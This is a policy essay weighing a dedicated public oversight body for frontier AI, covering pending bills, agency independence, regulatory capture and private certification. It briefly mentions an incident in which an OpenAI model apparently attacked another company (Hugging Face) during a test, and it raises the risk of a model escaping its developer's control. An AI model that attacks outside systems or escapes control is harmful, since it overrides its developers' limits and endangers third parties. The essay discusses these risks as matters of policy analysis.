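The small number of frontier AI companies is a problem, though. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single one can easily dominate it. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran an equivalent for frontier AI, they would be judging their closest competitors. They might treat each other leniently to avoid strict rules for themselves, or write rules that a new competitor couldn't afford to follow.

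Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. An AI oversight body could likewise reserve a majority of seats for outsiders, including consumer and civil rights groups. Those groups would then have votes on its rules and budget, which is more than the other designs here usually offer. Much would depend on who chose the outside members, since companies could look for people unlikely to challenge them.

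### Where the proposals stand

Proposals for a federal AI body predate the current bills. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office, describes a bipartisan plan for an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The main American proposals as of early December 2026 were as follows.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | What the government could stop | Status |
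|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Department, with private verifiers | Development, release or internal use, in an emergency | In House committees; since revised |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Release by companies that refuse testing | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release without approval | New Senate bill |
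| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Dangerous models | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Amodei's plan | Left to future legislation | Risky training | Outline, not a bill |

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and the House sent it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The original text would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, and neither would the MONITOR and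 SAFE AI bills.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, would give the job of oversight to the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the department would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days, and companies that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

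The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on emergencies. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let Homeland Security order them to act, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Other Senate efforts have stalled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have made companies legally responsible for taking care to prevent harm and overridden state AI laws. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety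 bill* (Belmore, 2026).

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but they will have to start over.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how quickly AI can be used to build better AI, and the overall pace of development. After training a much stronger model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

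The plan would make some of Anthropic's voluntary promises mandatory for every frontier company, and Anthropic says it has begun to follow it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside the company. The White House adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would control its own overseer. Anthropic has an interest in rules that suit it, but some of the proposed rules would also restrict its own work.

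Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If the companies comply, the United States will have private auditors before it has a public body to check them.

A narrower proposal in Britain is the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and accredit independent auditors, and companies would have to let these auditors in. The Authority would also have to consult the public about AI's risks and opportunities. Such bills rarely become law without government support. The government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law.

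International proposals are less developed. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect the most advanced AI projects and restrict their use. Governments would have to agree to let its inspectors in, just as companies now agree to admit METR. The United Nations has instead created a scientific panel on AI, which can review evidence but has no power over companies.

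### What "independent" means in law

Legislatures usually protect an agency's independence in three ways. They give its leaders fixed terms, so that a new government can't immediately replace them. They allow those leaders to be dismissed only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. And they give the agency a source of money that politicians can't easily cut.

A fixed term does little to protect a regulator's independence if the government can end it early. In 2011 Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority before the commissioner's term was over. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, because the threat of early removal could make a regulator obey politicians.

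American law has moved away from protecting regulators' independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the leaders of many federal agencies from such dismissals.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power includes writing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them, and suing them on the government's behalf. A federal AI regulator would almost certainly do at least one of these. Congress could still give the regulator's leaders fixed terms,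 but the president could probably remove them at any time.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, whose governors keep their protection from dismissal because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. An accident investigator that reported to Congress and could not punish anyone might qualify, so it is perhaps the easiest design to protect from a president, although no court has tested this.

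Private bodies don't avoid the problem entirely. The SEC can dismiss members of the accounting board, and the president can now probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners. The FRONTIER Act does little to secure independence. The commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time, would appoint the under secretary and could issue emergency orders without that official's agreement.

Funding an oversight body outside Congress's yearly budget may still be lawful. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve. But separate funding doesn't help an agency if its leader doesn't want to spend the money. In 2025 the Bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, declined to request its next instalment.

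The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit a president's influence. Congress could require Senate approval of an agency's leaders, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority of votes. These rules could stop a president from using an AI regulator to punish a company he disliked, but they would do little to stop him from making it ignore a company he favoured, because he could dismiss members and leave their seats empty. They could also delay an urgent order to shut down a dangerous model.

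Duties that apply automatically would protect better against an agency that did nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, companies would have to publish their redacted assessments within 30 days, whoever ran the Commerce Department. Congress could also give watchdogs the right to a reasoned answer when they complain, and let them go to court if none came. A president could still replace the official who had to answer, but a judge could order the replacement to reply.

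States have more freedom, because the ruling concerns only the federal government. California could create an AI commission whose members the governor could dismiss only for misconduct, if the state's constitution allowed it. But a federal law could override many of the commission's rules.

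## Should a dedicated oversight body be created?

The case for a public AI oversight body is stronger for inspecting companies than for approving or blocking model releases. Such a body could make companies hand over records and admit inspectors even if nobody can yet say how safe a model must be. To rule on releases, it would need a safety standard that evaluators don't have. Many opponents instead question whether a new body would serve the public or the largest AI companies.

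Supporters of an oversight body now include some of the companies it would supervise. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people on 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his plan for a law. The main opponents are President Trump, his adviser David Sacks, and many startup founders and investors.

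### Five premises

Supporters combine five claims:

1. AI companies hold information that outsiders need to judge the risks.
2. A company that lets outsiders in by agreement can later shut them out.
3. Competition punishes a company that holds back alone.
4. Existing agencies lack the expertise or the legal remit to supervise AI developers.
5. Decisions that could affect everyone should rest with a public authority.

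Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies control much of what outsiders learn about them. Dario Amodei wrote of Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted in Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general can already demand some records, and legislators could widen their powers instead of creating a new institution.

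Companies can withdraw access they gave by agreement, but it's unclear how often they would. No AI company is known to have expelled an embedded evaluator over a critical report, but the first embedding programme began only in October, and an evaluator who softened a report to keep its access would leave no trace. Congress could give evaluators a legal right of entry. Someone would then have to decide which evaluators qualify and settle their disputes with companies, which is much of what an oversight body would do.

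*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns of a commercial "race to the bottom", but Amodei also believes competition can produce a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He gives no figures, and the record on pauses suggests the opposite, since several leading companies have weakened their pledges or made them depend on what competitors do.

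Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, and it is trying out a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates the effects using a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The 14-day waits, if Anthropic kept them up, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for all companies would postpone it by about two months, even if it covered every improvement from January 2027. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, neither Anthropic's own measures nor Amodei's proposed rule would cause much delay.

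Sacks says companies that want to slow down should just do so. He opposes the antitrust waiver they asked for, which he said would let them "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Without a waiver, competitors who agree to slow down may break the law. A public rule that binds them all would avoid that problem.

The claim about existing agencies is only partly right. Their remits do have gaps. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under general laws, and the EU's AI Act exempts research. But a new body would recruit its experts from the same small pool as METR, the EU's AI Office and the companies.

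The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which the Commerce Department's testing centre would have to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and a company could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff to test models on time. A single body could, however, bring scarce specialists together. With only about five frontier companies to assess, the institute thinks a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

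The claim about public authority is partly moral. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with that power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks on the public's behalf.

Sacks would rely mainly on product liability and market pressure. Liability also involves a public authority, because courts make a company pay when its product injures someone. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that liability works well when companies understand the risks better than a regulator could, and that it costs less to administer because courts act only after an injury. It works badly when the harm could exceed everything a company owns, or when victims can't tell who hurt them. AI developers know their own models best, which supports Sacks's position.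 But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of lawsuits gives companies too little reason to prevent one.

### Would the industry capture it?

Capture is the oldest objection. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea is now closely associated with him. Stigler reasoned that if an industry got money from the government, new companies would enter to share it, while limits on entry would keep the gains among existing companies. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would seek such limits.

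Stigler's examples came from airlines and trucking. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let a new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across 48 states, weight limits were stricter where railways made shorter hauls, on which trucks competed best, even after Stigler accounted for road quality.

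Sacks makes a similar charge against Amodei's plan, writing that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In October he had criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic wrote. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Supporters of regulation can also be suspicious of the companies' motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

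Stigler probably overstated his case, as a retrospective in ProMarket argues, and his own data are less one-sided than his thesis. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest, because politicians gave small firms more weight than the market did. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version of the thesis from the economist Sam Peltzman, who thinks that even rules that do good overall can favour large firms, as drug-approval rules and the banking rules of 2010 did.

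Capture can also end. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, though by then the Board had protected the existing airlines for four decades.

A better way to judge Amodei's plan is to ask whom each rule would burden. A waiting period after training a much stronger model would mainly delay the leading companies, including Anthropic. Compulsory audits would burden smaller competitors more, unless the law exempted them. Sacks's objection is therefore much more convincing against the audits than against the waiting period. Large companies can also gain an advantage without a regulator, as some did when the White House showed them its unpublished testing framework.

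### Keeping the regulator separate

A regulator may also go easy on an industry because the government wants it to grow. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. During the 1960s, critics increasingly said that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location were too weak, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs, and Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, explain that the NRC began work in January 1975 alongside a separate research and development agency, which later became part of the Energy Department.

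The NRC (2014) has credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight", but it was describing its own origins. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the NRC, and that the agency could not ensure acceptable safety with its existing organisation and staff. Many of those staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. The split removed a conflict of interest, but it didn't quickly change how people worked.

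For AI, this history supports keeping an overseer out of any department that promotes the industry. Several bills in Congress would instead put the overseer in the Commerce Department. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's development work.

The comparison has limits because the government had largely created nuclear power, while AI companies raise money and find customers without a public agency to promote them. Separating regulation from promotion can also make a regulator too cautious, since people blame it for accidents but seldom for useful products that never appeared. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its safety work would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

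Even if the agency were separate, the president could probably dismiss its leaders at any time. President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Anyone who fears political control can reasonably ask why Congress should let a president's appointees decide which AI models companies may release.

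Presidents already have informal influence over AI testing, under rules the public can't read. A law could instead require published criteria, written reasons and court review. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for any decision to block a model. Lifland doubts that this would prevent disputed judgements while methods of assessing risk are so poor. He's probably right, but a judge could at least examine the written reasons.

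### Timing, overlap and relocation

The poor quality of current tests is also the main argument for waiting. If legislators write them into law, companies may spend years passing tests that measure the wrong thing. Dean Ball defended California's light rules for a similar reason.

But some duties don't depend on measuring danger well. A company can report incidents, keep records and admit inspectors without anyone agreeing on how risky its models are, and the information would help officials write better rules later. Lifland would cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which avoids the need to judge each model's safety. Waiting also lets AI get further ahead of the law. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei contrasts the "lightning pace" of AI with how slowly legislation moves. An agency that Congress approved next year would still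 need time to hire staff and write its rules.

A new body might also duplicate the work of existing regulators. The British government took this view in its 2023 white paper on AI, deciding against a new regulator because one could confuse companies and conflict with the expert bodies that already oversaw medicine, finance and other fields. This reasoning is sound for AI products, since a medical regulator is better placed than an AI agency to judge a tool that reads X-rays. The reasoning is weaker for a model that attacks another company during a test, before anyone has sold it for any purpose.

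An oversight body could concentrate on how companies develop models and use them internally. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests a similar division between federal and state law, leaving states free to regulate child safety and consumer protection. Some overlap would remain, because the way a company trains a model also affects how a chatbot responds to teenagers.

Opponents also fear that strict rules would drive companies or progress abroad. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he said within days that it had no plans to leave. The Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so moving their headquarters would not exempt them. This argument is weaker for models that a company trains and uses only internally, since it could do that work in another country.

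Foreign competitors are a harder problem, because an American agency could not stop a Chinese company from developing a dangerous model. Trump said of AI in September, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Amodei thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions if it also restricts exports of advanced chips. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If he is right, a national body could reduce some risks but could not solve the problem alone.

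### The cost to small and open-weight developers

Safety rules can be expensive even for a rich company, and a startup with the same duties might have to give up. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

Most proposals deal with this by exempting companies below a certain revenue or level of spending. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. The developer of such a model can't monitor its users or recall it once copies have spread. Requiring either would in effect ban publishing the weights. An oversight body could instead test the most capable of these models before release and leave the rest alone, although it could not reverse a mistake.

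Exemptions can also backfire, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for many mid-sized banks to reduce their costs, a change the bank's chief executive had lobbied for. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that weaker rules and a change in attitude had made supervisors less assertive. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Supervisors had rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly finding weaknesses in how it handled risk.

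Opponents of an AI body can fairly cite this case, because the supervisors had more legal power than METR has and the bank failed anyway. Supporters can answer that legislators and officials had chosen to weaken supervision. The case also suggests that deadlines and penalties for AI companies should apply automatically, so that officials can't keep postponing action, and that the rules should cover a fast-growing company before it becomes one of the largest.

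The comparison between banks and AI companies has limits. Silicon Valley Bank's published accounts showed large losses on its bonds, but no such figure shows whether a model would escape its developer's control. The government protected all of the bank's depositors within days, but it may have no way to reverse an AI catastrophe. Official reviews also usually examine failures, so they don't show how many banks supervisors saved.

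### Would private certification do better?

The White House and many founders would rather leave safety to the companies, with help from private evaluators. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the White House Accord. At Tech Week in San Francisco in October, founders and investors welcomed the government's hands-off approach, partly because they expected it to increase profits. Sacks has called the fear of AI a "panic" and says developers are responsible for safety, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

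A private certifier can change its tests quickly and pay salaries that a government can't match. Private certification has also worked in other industries. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical goods in the 1890s with the support of fire insurers. Manufacturers wanted its mark because insurers, shops and local building officials came to expect it. The insurers had a strong reason to want honest tests because they paid for fire damage.

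AI has no equivalent yet. Insurers have too few past losses to estimate the cost of a catastrophe, and most customers can't judge whether a certificate means anything. David Robinson, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI until he resigned, told the Associated Press that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law".

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a company helps to certify its own product. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do some of the certification work on its behalf, under a programme that Congress had created.

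The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's engineering and secrecy and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had conflicts of interest and sometimes did not pass on safety concerns, according to Business Jet Traveler. FAA managers also overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

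Democratic staff wrote the House report, and others judged the system less harshly. Good Morning America reported that Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, denied the system was broken but accepted that it could improve. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary also defended delegation. Congress kept the practice in a 2020 law but gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who do the delegated work.

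The 737 MAX case is good evidence against letting AI companies' own staff certify them. It is weaker evidence for a new agency, because the FAA was already a dedicated regulator with the power to ground planes. The FAA delegated work partly because it lacked the staff to do it all, and an AI body would face the same temptation. METR's position at Anthropic also differs from that of Boeing's certifiers, because Anthropic doesn't employ METR's staff. But aviation had decades of agreed safety standards and AI has very few, so an AI certificate would currently mean less than the one the 737 MAX received.

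The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the plane "was compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America. Any system of approval can create false assurance, because customers and officials may stop looking for problems once someone has certified a product.

Supporters of an AI oversight body have suggested two protections. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed a system in June that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a company couldn't choose the most lenient one. Amodei also argues that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A certified company would then still have a reason to look for dangers the evaluator missed. Neither protection would help much if the tests were poor.

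### Where the two sides agree and disagree

Sacks and Amodei agree on more than their public arguments suggest. Both want AI companies to remain liable for the harm they cause. Both accept that the most advanced developers may need rules that other companies don't. Sacks wrote that some ideas in the draft bill "could be reasonable" if they applied only to true frontier companies. Amodei's plan and the White House Accord both call for outside evaluators, although only Amodei would require them.

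Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

| Question | Supporters of a body tend to think | Opponents tend to think | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will smaller accidents give enough warning of a catastrophe? | Perhaps not | Yes, so courts and companies can adapt | Full reports of accidents and near misses |
| Will companies restrain themselves under competition? | Not for long | Yes, because customers and lawsuits punish carelessness | Whether evaluators keep their access after critical reports |
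| How much would the rules cost small developers? | Little, with sensible exemptions | Enough to drive some out | Companies' spending under the EU and California laws |
| Can evaluators recognise a dangerous model? | Well enough to justify some rules | Not well enough to decide releases | Whether separate teams reach the same result on one model |
| Would a public body stand up to companies and politicians? | Yes, with fixed duties and court review | No, it would serve one or the other | How the EU handles its first cases against American companies |

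The EU may soon provide evidence about liability too. From 9 December 2026, its law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person has to show that the software was defective, not that the company was careless. But the EU also has an AI regulator, so the evidence won't show clearly whether liability alone, which Sacks prefers, would be enough.

The most important question is probably whether accidents will give enough warning. Opponents can point out that OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, as they would expect a company to do after an embarrassing accident. Supporters can reply that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI learned of the attack only when the victim reported it. The damage was limited, but nobody knows whether the first serious failure of a more capable model would be small enough to learn from.
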